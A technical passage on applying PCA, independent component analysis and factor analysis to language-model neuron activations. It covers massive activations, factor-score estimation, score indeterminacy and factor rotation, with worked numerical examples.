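Cases like neuron 4 occur in real language models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a handful of activations in many language models are thousands of times larger than the rest. In one hidden state of LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation had a magnitude of 2,622, while the median was 0.2. The model's massive activations appeared in only two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

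The values of these activations hardly depend on the text. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest averaged 2,557 across 100 sequences, with a standard deviation of 141. Setting four of them to zero ruined the model's predictions, but setting them to their averages changed almost nothing. Sun and colleagues concluded that these activations act as constants that the model depends on.

Near-constant values can dominate the variance because they are present at some tokens and absent at others. Suppose a coordinate is 2,500 at the first token of every 128-token text and about 0 elsewhere. Its variance is (1/128)(127/128) × 2,500², or about 48,000. Four thousand other coordinates with a variance of 0.25 each add up to only 1,000, so this one coordinate accounts for 98 percent of the total. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves the related result that a first token whose activation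 vector is much longer than the others' necessarily creates one dominant singular value.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the effect in the middle layers of ten language models, where the first principal component held between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance. For several of the models, they then removed some tokens and refitted PCA. The table gives the first component's share of the variance, in percent, for texts of up to 128 tokens. Special tokens are markers that carry no words, such as one for the start of a text.

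| Model | All tokens | Without the first | Without the first or any special token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

Dropping one token per text solves the problem in GPT-2 but barely helps in Qwen-2.5-7B. Seemingly minor settings also matter. For example, Llama-3.1-8B normally receives a marker at the start of each text. When Delisle and Tan omitted it, the share was 98 percent, and dropping the first token lowered it only to 91 percent.

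The first component may also differ greatly between layers only one or two apart. In Pythia-160M, its share rose from 21 to 59 to 93 percent over three successive layers, then fell to 6 percent after the final normalization. In untrained copies of the network, it stayed near 4 or 5 percent throughout. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that the large values emerge abruptly in one layer, and *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) traces their first appearance to the feed-forward part of an early layer.

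Unlike neuron 4, real outliers are not independent. The two coordinates in LLaMA2-7B take their extreme values at the same tokens, one positive and the other negative, so they correlate strongly. Neither standardizing nor factor analysis will set them aside, and the analysis is likely to produce a factor that loads on them and on any other neuron that behaves differently at the first token. Such a factor is real, but it mostly indicates a token's position. Standardizing also compresses the rest of an outlier coordinate's variation. In the example with 128 tokens, the first token lies 11 standard deviations above the mean, and the other 127 values are nearly identical.

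It is often better to take all the rows from the same position in the text, because centring then removes a large constant. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) fits a separate PCA for each combination of layer and position, without scaling. The first component still explains 44 to 71 percent of the variance at the main positions, so a dominant component alone is not evidence of an outlier.

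An analyst can also remove the rows with extreme values, though the results then apply only to the rows that remain. Delisle and Tan trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few features at a time, on GPT-2 activations without the rows whose length was over ten times the median. On ordinary tokens, it left 9.3 percent of the variance unexplained, about the same as an autoencoder trained on every row (9.4 percent). On all tokens, however, the autoencoder trained on filtered rows had a squared error 3.5 times the total variance. Factor loadings fitted to filtered rows may also fit the removed tokens poorly, because those tokens did not constrain the fit.

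Not every network has the problem. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that models with very large activations in their middle layers needed only one or two components to explain 50 to 90 percent of the variance there, while others needed hundreds. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), changing the training algorithm was enough to produce a 1.4-billion-parameter model without the usual outliers. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) found no significant outliers in two designs that alter how layers pass on their outputs. But in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), small models with a separate protected channel for their answers developed the outliers again inside that channel. Computing the maximum, median and variance of each column is a quick way to check whether a matrix has the problem.

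### Independent component analysis

PCA and factor analysis depend only on the covariance matrix, whereas ICA also uses the shape of the distributions. A mixture of independent quantities is usually closer to a normal distribution than the quantities themselves are, so combinations of neurons whose distributions are as far from normal as possible are good candidates for the original quantities, called sources.

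Liu, Gao and colleagues set out the steps of FastICA, the most common algorithm.

1. Centre the data and whiten them, which means replacing the activations with their principal components, each rescaled to variance 1. Call the result z.
2. For each source, choose a starting list of weights w and update it repeatedly by the rule w ← E[z g(wᵀz)] − E[g′(wᵀz)] w, where E is the average over inputs. A common choice for g is the hyperbolic tangent. After each update, rescale w to length 1.
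3. Keep the weight lists of different sources orthogonal, so that they do not all converge on the same source.
4. When the weights stop changing, collect them as the rows of a matrix W. The sources on one input are Wz.
5. Undo the whitening to get the mixing matrix, VL^(1/2)W⁻¹, where L is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues ℓₖ.

The columns of the mixing matrix are the loadings, because they give each neuron's change in activation when a source of variance 1 rises by one unit. VL^(1/2) is the matrix of PCA loadings, so ICA in this form recombines the PCA loadings. ICA therefore has no uniquenesses either. A neuron's squared loadings have the same sum as in PCA with the same number of components, so the sum is inflated by the same amount. ICA also loses whatever the whitening step drops. With the four unstandardized neurons and one component, it would return neuron 4, as PCA does. If the sources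 are all normally distributed, the whitened data has the same distribution in every direction, so ICA can't identify the sources.

Outliers can prevent FastICA from converging. Liu and Han ran it on the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small with a million tokens per layer, under the standard rule that every component must stop changing. It converged in two layers, and in eight after they divided each row by its length. When they required only 95 percent of the components to converge, the counts rose to six layers without this scaling and ten with it.

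### Activations that are mostly zero

A rectified neuron outputs its weighted sum when that sum is positive and 0 otherwise, so it may output 0 on most inputs. Such a distribution is far from normal, which can help ICA, but it fits the assumptions of factor analysis badly. The fitted factor model can predict negative activations, which the neuron cannot produce. It also gives the remainder ε the same variance on every input, although the neuron's output stays at 0 whenever it is off.

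Rectification distorts the correlations as well. Suppose a normally distributed quantity f drives two neurons, one that outputs f when f is positive and another that outputs −f when f is negative. Rectification changes their correlation from −1 to −0.47. If there are several neurons of each kind, those of the same kind correlate perfectly, and no single factor can reproduce correlations of both 1 and −0.47. Factor analysis then needs two factors for the single quantity f, one for each sign.

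The distortion is greater when neurons are rarely active. Two neurons that are each active on 2 percent of inputs, but never on the same input, have a correlation of only about −0.02, so they look unrelated. Positive correlations, by contrast, can come from very few inputs. If two neurons are each active on 10 inputs out of 10,000, always at the same strength, and share five of those inputs, their correlation is 0.5. Standardizing gives this pair the same influence on the loadings as two neurons that are active all the time. It is sensible to drop neurons that are active on only a few inputs before standardizing, or to add more inputs.

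The loadings are still meaningful because they summarize covariances, which exist for any distribution. But the likelihood is less reliable, and so are tests that rely on it, such as those for choosing the number of factors. The problem is smaller where researchers usually record activations in language models. The output of a transformer layer is a sum that can take either sign, and many feed-forward layers use smooth functions that come close to zero without staying there.

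### Eigenvectors and loadings

Software often returns something other than loadings, sometimes under a misleading name. The Python library scikit-learn stores the results of all three methods in the attribute `components_`, with one row per component. The rows are unit-length eigenvectors for PCA and loadings for factor analysis. For FastICA, they are the weights that turn activations into source values, and the loadings are in a separate attribute, `mixing_`. In R, the function `princomp` calls unit-length eigenvectors "loadings".

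An eigenvector shows each neuron's relative weight in a component, but not how strongly the component affects any of them. Grant and colleagues read its entries as weights from the component to the neurons, which is consistent with their model, in which component k keeps its own variance ℓₖ instead of having variance 1. But a cutoff meant for loadings can select the wrong neurons if it is applied to these entries. Suppose 1,000 standardized neurons all correlate with each other at 0.5. Each has a loading of 0.71 on the first component, but its entry in the eigenvector is 1/√1,000, or 0.03. A cutoff of 0.3 would include every neuron if applied to the loadings, but none if applied to the eigenvector entries.

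Scaling an eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue multiplies every entry by the same number, so the order of the neurons within a component stays the same. The scaling therefore does not affect the rank correlations that Fiacco and colleagues calculated between loadings and probe weights, but it does affect comparisons across components. For example, a neuron with an entry of 0.5 in each of two eigenvectors, whose eigenvalues are 16 and 0.04, has loadings of 2 and 0.1.

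### Transposed data

The other common confusion is about the matrix's orientation. Some fields put inputs in rows and others put neurons there. Grant and colleagues put neurons in rows, so the neuron weights in their decomposition are in U, not V. For PCA, the choice mostly just changes the labels, because transposing a matrix swaps U and V, but it also affects centring. Software usually subtracts the mean of each column. If the columns are inputs, this removes each input's average over neurons and leaves the neurons' own means in place.

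For ICA, transposing the activation matrix changes the model. ICA writes the observed signals as a mixing matrix multiplied by a source matrix. (Textbooks call the mixing matrix A, but it is not the activation matrix.) If each observed signal is one neuron's activity over all inputs, a column of the mixing matrix holds the neuron weights of one pathway, and a row of the source matrix holds its activity. If each observed signal is instead the activity of all neurons on one input, a row of the source matrix holds the neuron weights, and a column of the mixing matrix holds the pathway's activity.

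The independence assumption differs between the two arrangements. In the first, the activity of one pathway on an input should give no information about the activity of another. In the second, a neuron's weight in one pathway should give no information about its weight in another. Brain-imaging researchers call the second arrangement spatial ICA. Liu, Ning and colleagues use it for language models, so they read their networks of neurons from the rows of the source matrix, and they note that conventional ICA would put them in the mixing matrix. Liu, Gao and colleagues used FastICA and took their networks from the mixing matrix. They describe the networks as its rows, while the later paper by Liu, Ning and colleagues describes them as its columns. With one observed signal per neuron, the networks are the columns, and they would be the rows only if the matrix were transposed.

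An analyst can usually tell from a matrix's shape whether it holds neuron weights, because each set of weights must have N entries. When N equals M, or when it is unclear whether the software has rescaled its output, the analyst can check the output of PCA or conventional ICA by calculating the loadings, which are the covariances over the inputs between a component's activity, rescaled to variance 1, and each neuron's activity.

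## Computing pathway activity from loadings

Loadings describe how neurons respond to a pathway. To find the inputs on which the pathway is active, an analyst also needs the factor's value on each row of A, but fitting the model gives only an estimate. This estimate, called a factor score, is a weighted sum of the neurons' mean-centered activations.

Using the loadings as weights can give the same sum for inputs that are very different under the factor model. In the earlier three-neuron example, the loadings are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Take an input with standardized activations (2, 0, 0), where neuron 1 is two standard deviations above its mean and the others are at their means. The loading-weighted sum is 1.8 for this input and also for (0, 2, 2).

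The reason is the uniquenesses, which are 0.19, 0.64 and 0.91. Neuron 1 has little unshared activity. If the factor were at 2, the expected activation of neuron 1 would be 1.8, and a value of 0 would be about four standard deviations too low. Neurons 2 and 3 have a lot of unshared activity, so a small factor value plus some unshared activity in these two neurons is a better explanation of (0, 2, 2).

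A loading is a coefficient for predicting a neuron's activity from a factor. Scoring estimates the factor from the activity of all the neurons, so it needs different coefficients.

### The regression estimate

The psychologists Louis Thurstone and Godfrey Thomson proposed choosing the weights that minimize the average squared error in predicting the factor.

1. For one factor, write the estimate as bᵀ(x − μ), where b holds one weight per neuron, and choose b to minimize the average of (f − bᵀ(x − μ))² over inputs.
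2. Set the derivative with respect to each weight to zero. This gives Cov(x)b = Cov(x, f), so the estimate must have the same covariance with every neuron as the factor has.
3. The covariances between the factor and the neurons are its loadings, because the factor has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the remainders. The weights are therefore Cov(x)⁻¹λ. For all K factors together, they form the matrix B = Λᵀ(ΛΛᵀ + Ψ)⁻¹, which the expectation step of the EM algorithm also uses.
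4. Multiplying out shows that ΛᵀΨ⁻¹(ΛΛᵀ + Ψ) = (I + ΛᵀΨ⁻¹Λ)Λᵀ. Multiply both sides by the inverse of I + ΛᵀΨ⁻¹Λ on the left and by the inverse of ΛΛᵀ + Ψ on the right. The result is B = (I + ΛᵀΨ⁻¹Λ)⁻¹ΛᵀΨ⁻¹.

The regression estimate is then

f̂ = (I + ΛᵀΨ⁻¹Λ)⁻¹ΛᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μ).

The second form of B takes much less computation, because the matrix to invert has K rows instead of N. Shafran and colleagues use it on language models, where that matrix has 10 rows instead of thousands.

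The formula is also easier to interpret in this form because ΛᵀΨ⁻¹ divides each loading by the neuron's uniqueness, so a neuron with a lot of activity of its own counts for less. For the three neurons, the ratios are 0.9/0.19 = 4.74, 0.6/0.64 = 0.94 and 0.3/0.91 = 0.33. With one factor, the rest of the formula is a single number, 1/(1 + 0.9²/0.19 + 0.6²/0.64 + 0.3²/0.91) = 1/5.92. Multiplying the ratios by this number gives weights of 0.80, 0.16 and 0.06. Neuron 1 has three times the loading of neuron 3 but about 14 times the weight. The input (2, 0, 0) gets a score of 1.60, and (0, 2, 2) gets 0.43.

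The average squared error is also 1/5.92, or 0.17, for a typical error of 0.41. If the factors and remainders are normally distributed, no other rule has a smaller average squared error, and the typical error is the same for every kind of input. If they are not, the estimate is only the best weighted sum, and a nonlinear rule might do better for rectified neurons.

### Bartlett's estimate

The statistician Maurice Bartlett took a different approach in 1937. He treated the factor values on one input as fixed unknowns and looked for the values that best reproduce that input's activations. The quantity to minimize is the sum over neurons of (xⱼ − μⱼ − λⱼ₁f₁ − λⱼ₂f₂ − …)²/ψⱼ. Dividing by ψⱼ makes a mismatch count for less in a neuron with high uniqueness. At the minimum, ΛᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μ − Λf) is zero, and solving for f gives

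f̂ = (ΛᵀΨ⁻¹Λ)⁻¹ΛᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μ).

Bartlett's estimate differs from the regression estimate only in leaving out the term I, which comes from the assumption that the factors have mean 0 and variance 1. In the regression estimate, this assumption pulls scores towards 0, because an extreme score is more likely to be partly due to the remainders. In the three-neuron example, Bartlett's divisor is 4.92 instead of 5.92. The weights are 0.96, 0.19 and 0.07, and the two inputs score 1.92 and 0.51.

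Bartlett's scores are unbiased. On inputs where the factor is exactly 2, they average 2, whereas the regression scores average 1.66. But Bartlett's scores scatter more, and their average squared error is 0.20, compared with 0.17 for the regression scores. With a single factor, the two kinds of score are proportional, so they rank inputs in the same order and have the same correlation with any other variable.

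### Several pathways

With more than one factor, the scoring weights for a pathway also depend on the loadings for the other pathways. Suppose we know the loadings of two standardized neurons on two pathways. Neuron 1 has a loading of 0.6 on both, and neuron 2 has a loading of 0 on the first and 0.8 on the second. The regression weights for the first pathway are 0.78 for neuron 1 and −0.37 for neuron 2. Neuron 2 has a sizeable negative weight, even though it has no loading on the first pathway, because its activity helps estimate how much of neuron 1's activity comes from the second pathway.

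The two estimates no longer rank the inputs in the same order. The regression score for the first pathway has a correlation of 0.25 with the second factor, even though the factors are uncorrelated. Bartlett's score has no correlation with the second factor, a property that Oklahoma State University's *Resources for Computing and Evaluating Factor Scores* calls "univocal". In this example, however, Bartlett's score has an average squared error of 1.34, compared with 0.53 for the regression score and 1 for giving every input a score of 0.

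An analyst who wants to say that one pathway was active and another was not has reason to prefer Bartlett's estimate, provided there are enough neurons to keep the error small. The regression estimate is better for predicting the factor itself.

*Reliability estimates for three factor score predictors* (Beauducel, Harms and Hilger, 2016) compares the estimates by their reliability, which is the correlation between scores from one set of measurements and scores from a hypothetical second set with the same loadings and uniquenesses but unrelated remainders. Regression scores are never less reliable than Bartlett's, and the two are equally reliable when there is only one factor or when each measurement loads on only one. For the three neurons, the reliability is 0.83. In a network, the second set would be a different group of neurons, so getting the same score from the same input twice is not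 evidence of reliability in this sense.

### Exact scores in PCA

A principal component is by definition a weighted sum of the neurons' activity, so its scores can be computed exactly. An analyst subtracts the means, multiplies by the eigenvector, and divides by √ℓₖ to get scores with variance 1. The weight of neuron j is then λⱼₖ/ℓₖ, where λⱼₖ is its PCA loading. Because ℓₖ is the same for every neuron, the loadings are the right weights apart from scale. The documentation of the R package `psych`, published by the Personality Project, includes a scoring method that uses component loadings as weights.

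This holds only for the original components. ICA scores are also exact, but ICA recombines the components, and its scoring weights are generally not proportional to its loadings. Sparse autoencoders compute scores with a separately trained encoder.

The table applies four sets of weights to the three neurons. The last column gives the squared correlation between the score and the factor.

| Weights | Values | Score of (2, 0, 0) | Score of (0, 2, 2) | Squared correlation |
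|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor loadings | 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0.77 |
| Regression | 0.80, 0.16, 0.06 | 1.60 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Bartlett | 0.96, 0.19, 0.07 | 1.92 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| First principal component | 0.51, 0.48, 0.32 | 1.01 | 1.61 | 0.71 |

PCA ranks the two inputs in the opposite order from factor analysis. Its scores are exact values of the principal component, but that component approximates the factor less well than any of the other three sums. The loading-weighted sum also approximates the factor less well than neuron 1 alone, whose squared correlation with the factor is 0.81, because it gives the other two neurons too much weight.

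Dividing the loading-weighted sum by the sum of squared loadings, 1.26, does not help, because both inputs still get the same score, 1.43. Bartlett's method would also give this score if all the uniquenesses were equal. A comparison over the whole data set would not show much of a problem either, since the loading-weighted sums and the regression scores have a correlation of 0.96. The difference matters when someone looks at individual inputs, for instance to name a pathway from the texts where it is most active. Shafran and colleagues label each factor from the 12 texts with the highest scores and the 12 with the lowest.

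In scikit-learn, the `transform` method of `FactorAnalysis` returns regression scores. Multiplying the activations by `components_` instead gives the loading-weighted sum. For PCA, `transform` returns the exact projection, which has variance ℓₖ unless the user asks for whitening.

### Factor indeterminacy

Factor scores would still be estimates even with unlimited inputs and exactly known loadings and uniquenesses, because the activations do not determine the factors. On each input, the three-neuron model has three equations and four unknowns (the factor and three remainders). In general, a model with N neurons and K factors has N equations and N + K unknowns.

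The model also requires the factor to have variance 1 and to be uncorrelated with the remainders, but many different sets of values meet these requirements. We can construct one from the regression scores, which have variance 0.83, by tossing a coin for each input and adding 0.41 to its score for heads or subtracting 0.41 for tails.

- The coin adds a variance of 0.17, so the new values have variance 1.
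- The coin has nothing to do with the neurons, so the new values have the same covariances with them as the regression scores, which are the loadings.
- Subtracting the new values times the loadings from the activations leaves remainders that are uncorrelated with the new values and with each other, and whose variances are the uniquenesses.

The new values fit the factor model perfectly, even though a coin toss determines part of each one. Swapping heads and tails gives a second set that fits equally well. For the input (2, 0, 0), the value is 2.01 in one set and 1.19 in the other. If the model requires normal distributions, draws from a normal distribution with variance 0.17 can replace the coin tosses.

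The correlation between the two sets is 0.83 − 0.17 = 0.66, the lowest possible for two sets of scores that both fit. In general, the minimum is 2ρ² − 1, where ρ² is the squared correlation between the factor and its regression estimate. Louis Guttman analysed the problem in 1955. *How is indeterminacy assessed and how are factor score estimates evaluated?*, an Oklahoma State University guide connected with James Grice's 2001 paper on factor scores, refers readers to Guttman for the formulas.

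In a network, the competing sets could be two properties of the text, each with correlations of exactly 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 with the three neurons. Both match the loadings, so either could be the factor, yet their correlation with each other may be as low as 0.66. Matching the loadings is therefore not enough to identify what a pathway represents.

When loadings are weaker, two sets of scores that fit perfectly can differ even more. Personality Project's *Factor Score Indeterminacy estimates* gives an example with six measurements and two factors. Three measurements have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on the first factor, and the other three have loadings of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 on the second. ρ² is 0.77 for the first factor and 0.38 for the second. For the second factor, 2ρ² − 1 is −0.23, so two perfectly fitting sets of scores can be negatively correlated.

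The statistician E. B. Wilson noticed the problem almost a century ago, but *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy* (Waller, 2023) finds that few textbooks mention it and that many researchers who use factor analysis do not know about it.

Factor scores are indeterminate even when the loadings are fixed. This problem is different from rotation, which replaces the factors with combinations of them and changes the loadings to match. A model with a single factor can't be rotated, apart from flipping the factor's sign, but its scores are still indeterminate. Recording more neurons can remove the indeterminacy, but choosing a rotation does not.

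### More neurons

For one factor, let S be the sum of λⱼ²/ψⱼ over all neurons. Then ρ² = S/(1 + S). Every neuron with a nonzero loading increases S, because the neurons' remainders are unrelated and increasingly cancel out. The table shows the effect when every neuron has a loading of 0.3, like the weakest of the three in the example.

| Neurons | ρ² | Lowest correlation between two valid sets of scores |
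|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | −0.54 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Fifty weak neurons determine the factor about as well as the original three. With a thousand weak neurons, indeterminacy hardly matters. It is mainly a concern for pathways with few neurons or very low loadings, and for pathways whose loadings closely resemble another pathway's. In the last case, the neurons may determine the sum of the two factors well but not their difference.

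Using loadings as weights also does less harm when there are many neurons, but only if pathways do not overlap. If each of the three neurons has ten copies, all with unrelated remainders, the squared correlation with the factor is 0.97 for the loading-weighted sum and 0.98 for the regression score. Suppose instead that a thousand neurons have a loading of 0.3 on one pathway, and that half of them also have a loading of 0.3 on a second. Apart from the remainders, the loading-weighted sum for the first pathway is 90f₁ + 45f₂. Recording more neurons of the same kinds would not change this two-to-one mixture, but the regression weights correct for it.

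### Poor fit and changing loadings

The values of ρ² above assume that the factor model is correct. *How to improve the regression factor score predictor when individuals have different factor loadings* (Beauducel, Hilger and Weide, 2025) gives a formula for the case where the recorded covariances differ from those the model implies. For one factor, the estimated correlation between score and factor is the variance the model implies for the regression scores, divided by their actual standard deviation. In the three-neuron example, the implied variance is 0.83. If the actual variance were 1, the estimated correlation would fall from 0.91 to 0.83. Comparing the implied and actual variances is an easy check on any fitted model.

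Beauducel and colleagues are mainly concerned with loadings that differ between rows, which in psychology represent people. In an activation matrix, this would mean that a neuron responds strongly to a factor in some texts and weakly in others. The covariance matrix may not reveal this variation. They cite a proof that if the loadings vary independently and follow normal distributions, the covariances are the same as with constant loadings. They also cite findings that such variation makes factor scores less accurate, and that Bartlett scores lose more accuracy than regression scores.

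Their remedy estimates separate loadings for each person by refitting the factor model with that person left out. In simulations, this improved the scores when loadings varied substantially. A million tokens would require a million fits, which would be impractical. Shafran and colleagues let loadings vary with less computation by dividing the activations into regions, each with its own mean and loadings. Each region therefore has its own scoring weights, so the same change in a neuron's activation can affect the scores differently in different regions.

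### Activity ordered in time

All the scoring rules so far treat each row of A separately and ignore the order of the rows. In brain recordings, the rows are ordered in time, and a neuron's activity at any one moment is noisy. If the factors change gradually, the activity just before and after a moment contains information about the factors at that moment.

Gaussian-process factor analysis, which Yu and colleagues introduced in their study of reaching movements, keeps the factor model's equation at every moment but assumes that a factor's values at nearby moments are correlated, with the correlation falling as the moments get further apart. Bishop, Hesselink and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep probabilistic model synthesis enables unified modeling of whole-brain neural activity across individual subjects* that ordinary factor analysis assumes the factor values in each row are independent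 of those in other rows, whereas a time-series model can make an assumption about the whole trajectory.

To get the scores, we stack the factor values at all moments of a trial into one list, with assumed covariance matrix G. We stack the activations, loadings and uniquenesses to match, then use the same regression formula with G⁻¹ in place of I. Each score is now a weighted sum of activations over neurons and moments.

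For example, suppose the three neurons have activations (0, 2, 2) at one moment and (2, 0, 0) at the next, and the factor's values at the two moments have a correlation of 0.8. Scoring the moments separately gives 0.43 and 1.60, while scoring them together gives 0.75 and 1.45 and lowers the average squared error from 0.17 to 0.14.

Tokens in a text also have an order, but smoothing is harder to justify for a language model. A pathway that responds to punctuation may switch on for one token and off for the next, and smoothing would spread its activity over neighbouring words. In models that process text from left to right, a smoothed score would also depend on later tokens, which can't have affected the activations at the current one.

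## Why the same activity allows many sets of loadings

Infinitely many sets of loadings fit the correlations between neurons equally well. An analyst can mix the factors of a fitted model without changing the fit, and each mixture has its own loadings and suggests different pathways. This ambiguity in the loadings is separate from the indeterminacy of factor scores.

### Rotating the factors

Let R be an orthogonal matrix with K rows and K columns, so that RRᵀ = I. It turns the axes of the factor space, and may also reflect them, without changing any lengths or angles. Inserting RRᵀ into the factor model changes nothing:

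x = μ + Λf + ε = μ + (ΛR)(Rᵀf) + ε.

The new loadings are ΛR and the new factors are Rᵀf. The new factors are also uncorrelated and have variance 1, because their covariance matrix is RᵀR = I. The covariance matrix of the neurons stays the same too:

(ΛR)(ΛR)ᵀ + Ψ = ΛRRᵀΛᵀ + Ψ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ.

For example, suppose four standardized neurons have the loadings in the second column of the table. The third column shows the loadings after a 45-degree rotation, where R has rows (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71).

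| Neuron | Original loadings | Rotated loadings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, 0 | 0.57, −0.57 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0 | 0.57, −0.57 |
| 3 | 0, 0.8 | 0.57, 0.57 |
| 4 | 0, 0.8 | 0.57, 0.57 |

Every squared loading in the third column is 0.32 before rounding. The correlation between neurons 1 and 2 is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with the original loadings and 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64 with the rotated ones. The correlation between neurons 1 and 3 is 0 with the original loadings and 0.32 − 0.32 = 0 with the rotated ones. Each neuron's communality is 0.64 and its uniqueness 0.36 in both versions.

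The original loadings suggest two separate pathways of two neurons each. The rotated loadings suggest one pathway that includes all four neurons and another that raises neurons 3 and 4 while lowering 1 and 2. The rotation also changes pathway activity. An input with factor values (2, 0) has values (1.41, −1.41) after the rotation, so both pathways are active on it instead of one.

Recording more inputs would make the covariance matrix more precise, but it would not distinguish the two sets of loadings, because both imply the same matrix. A rotation has one angle to choose with two factors and K(K − 1)/2 with K factors, or 45 for the ten-factor models that Shafran and colleagues fitted. They note that factor analysis identifies only the subspace that the factors span, and that interpreting a single axis requires an additional convention for choosing the rotation.

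PCA has such a convention, ordering components by variance, but the order can depend on tiny differences. In the example, the two largest eigenvalues are both 1.64, so ordering by variance doesn't distinguish the two versions. If each neuron in one pair also had a correlation of 0.01 with each neuron in the other, the eigenvalues would be 1.66 and 1.62, and PCA would return the version in which every neuron has sizeable loadings on both components.

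Software defaults differ too. R's `factanal` rotates the loadings unless the user turns rotation off, while scikit-learn's `FactorAnalysis` rotates them only on request.

### Signs and order

Swapping two columns of Λ, or reversing all the signs in a column, is a special case of rotation. Ten columns can be reordered and have their signs reversed in 2¹⁰ × 10!, or about 3.7 billion, ways.

The statement "this neuron belongs to pathway 3" depends on the order of the columns, which can change when the analyst refits the model. The same group of neurons may then come out as pathway 5, making the statement wrong even though the group still exists. To compare two fits, the analyst therefore has to match pathways by their loadings rather than their numbers.

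Reversing a factor's sign turns a loading of 0.7 into −0.7, and the inputs with the highest scores become those with the lowest. The same neurons still belong to the factor if the analyst defines membership by the absolute size of the loading. Whether two neurons' loadings have the same sign or opposite signs also doesn't change. To allow for sign reversal, Liu and Han have people who label ICA components look at inputs with strongly negative scores as well as strongly positive ones where necessary.

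Other rotations can change which neurons belong to a factor. Neuron 1 has a loading of 0 on the second factor in one version and −0.57 in the other, and reordering the factors or changing their signs cannot make the two versions match.

### Varimax

The most common way to choose a rotation is varimax, which the psychologist Henry Kaiser published in 1958. It selects the orthogonal rotation that maximizes

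V = Σₖ [ (1/N) Σⱼ λⱼₖ⁴ − ( (1/N) Σⱼ λⱼₖ² )² ],

where the λⱼₖ are the rotated loadings. The expression in square brackets is the variance of the squared loadings in column k. It is large when a few neurons have large loadings and the rest have loadings near zero. As *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (2024) puts it, the criterion makes large loadings larger and small ones smaller.

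For the four neurons, rotating the loadings by an angle θ gives V = 0.205 cos²(2θ). V is 0.205 for the original loadings and 0 at 45 degrees, so varimax, which maximizes V, selects the solution that separates the neurons into two pairs. V is 0.205 again at 90 degrees, where the factors have only swapped order and one has changed sign.

Neurons with high communality have more influence on V. Kaiser suggested removing this difference by rescaling each neuron's loadings before the rotation so that their squares add up to 1.

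A tidy varimax solution is not evidence that the pathways are separate. Suppose longer texts raise the activation of all four neurons, while computer code, compared with prose, raises the activation of neurons 3 and 4 and lowers that of neurons 1 and 2. The rotated loadings in the table would then be correct, but varimax would still return two separate pairs of neurons.

*Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (2026) includes a simulation in which varimax fails in a similar way. The paper studies partial least squares, which looks for combinations of variables that vary together with an outcome. The simulated data contained a main predictor and a second direction at an angle to it. After varimax, the second axis matched that second direction little better than a random axis would, yet it still helped predict the outcome on new data. The paper therefore treats varimax as a descriptive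 aid and tests the significance of the unrotated components and the whole set, but not of individual rotated axes.

Varimax is most reliable when each neuron belongs to only one pathway. *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* links varimax's success in that case to proofs that sufficiently sparse loadings are identifiable. But Fiacco and colleagues assumed that a neuron can have several functions, and there is less reason to trust varimax when a typical neuron takes part in more pathways.

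### Correlated factors

Varimax keeps the factors uncorrelated, which may be unrealistic. Capital letters and names tend to occur together in English text, so a pathway for one should be correlated with a pathway for the other. Oblique rotation allows this. If Φ is the correlation matrix of the factors, the model implies

Cov(x) = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ.

People might now call either of two matrices the loadings. The pattern matrix, Λ, holds the coefficients of the factor model, as before. The structure matrix, ΛΦ, holds the covariances between neurons and factors. Portes and Small (2020), in *Navigating differential structures in complex networks*, derive this relationship and point out that the two matrices are equal when the factors are orthogonal.

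Suppose the four neurons keep their original loadings as pattern coefficients, but the factors have a correlation of 0.5. Neuron 1 then has pattern coefficients of 0.8 and 0, and structure coefficients of 0.8 and 0.4. With a cutoff of 0.3, it belongs only to the first pathway by its pattern coefficients, but to both pathways by its structure coefficients. A study that uses oblique rotation needs to state which matrix it reports and give the factor correlations, Φ.

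Models with correlated and uncorrelated factors fit these neurons equally well, so we cannot tell from the data whether the factors are correlated. After varimax, which keeps the factors uncorrelated, neuron 1 has loadings of 0.77 and 0.21. The 0.21 could mean that the neuron takes part in a second pathway, or only that the analyst has forced two correlated pathways to be uncorrelated. Oblique rotation, which allows correlated factors, also has more free parameters, K(K − 1) compared with K(K − 1)/2 for orthogonal rotation.

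### Sparsity penalties

An analyst can choose the rotation while fitting the model, rather than afterwards, by adding a penalty to the fitting criterion, usually the sum of the absolute values of the loadings. For the four neurons, this sum is 3.2 for the original loadings and 4.5 after the 45-degree rotation, so the penalized fit favours the original loadings. The penalty also shrinks the loadings, which makes the fit slightly worse.

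The sparsity penalty can apply to pathway activity instead of loadings. A pathway with sparse loadings includes few neurons, while a pathway with sparse activity is active on few inputs, even if it includes every neuron. A network could have either kind of sparsity without the other, and the two penalties can select different rotations.

### When the data can determine the rotation

As with ICA, no amount of data can identify the rotation if the factors are independent and normally distributed, because the cloud of points looks the same after any rotation. Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin showed in 1956 that all rotations fit equally well in this case, and many statisticians concluded that rotated factors could not be estimates of anything.

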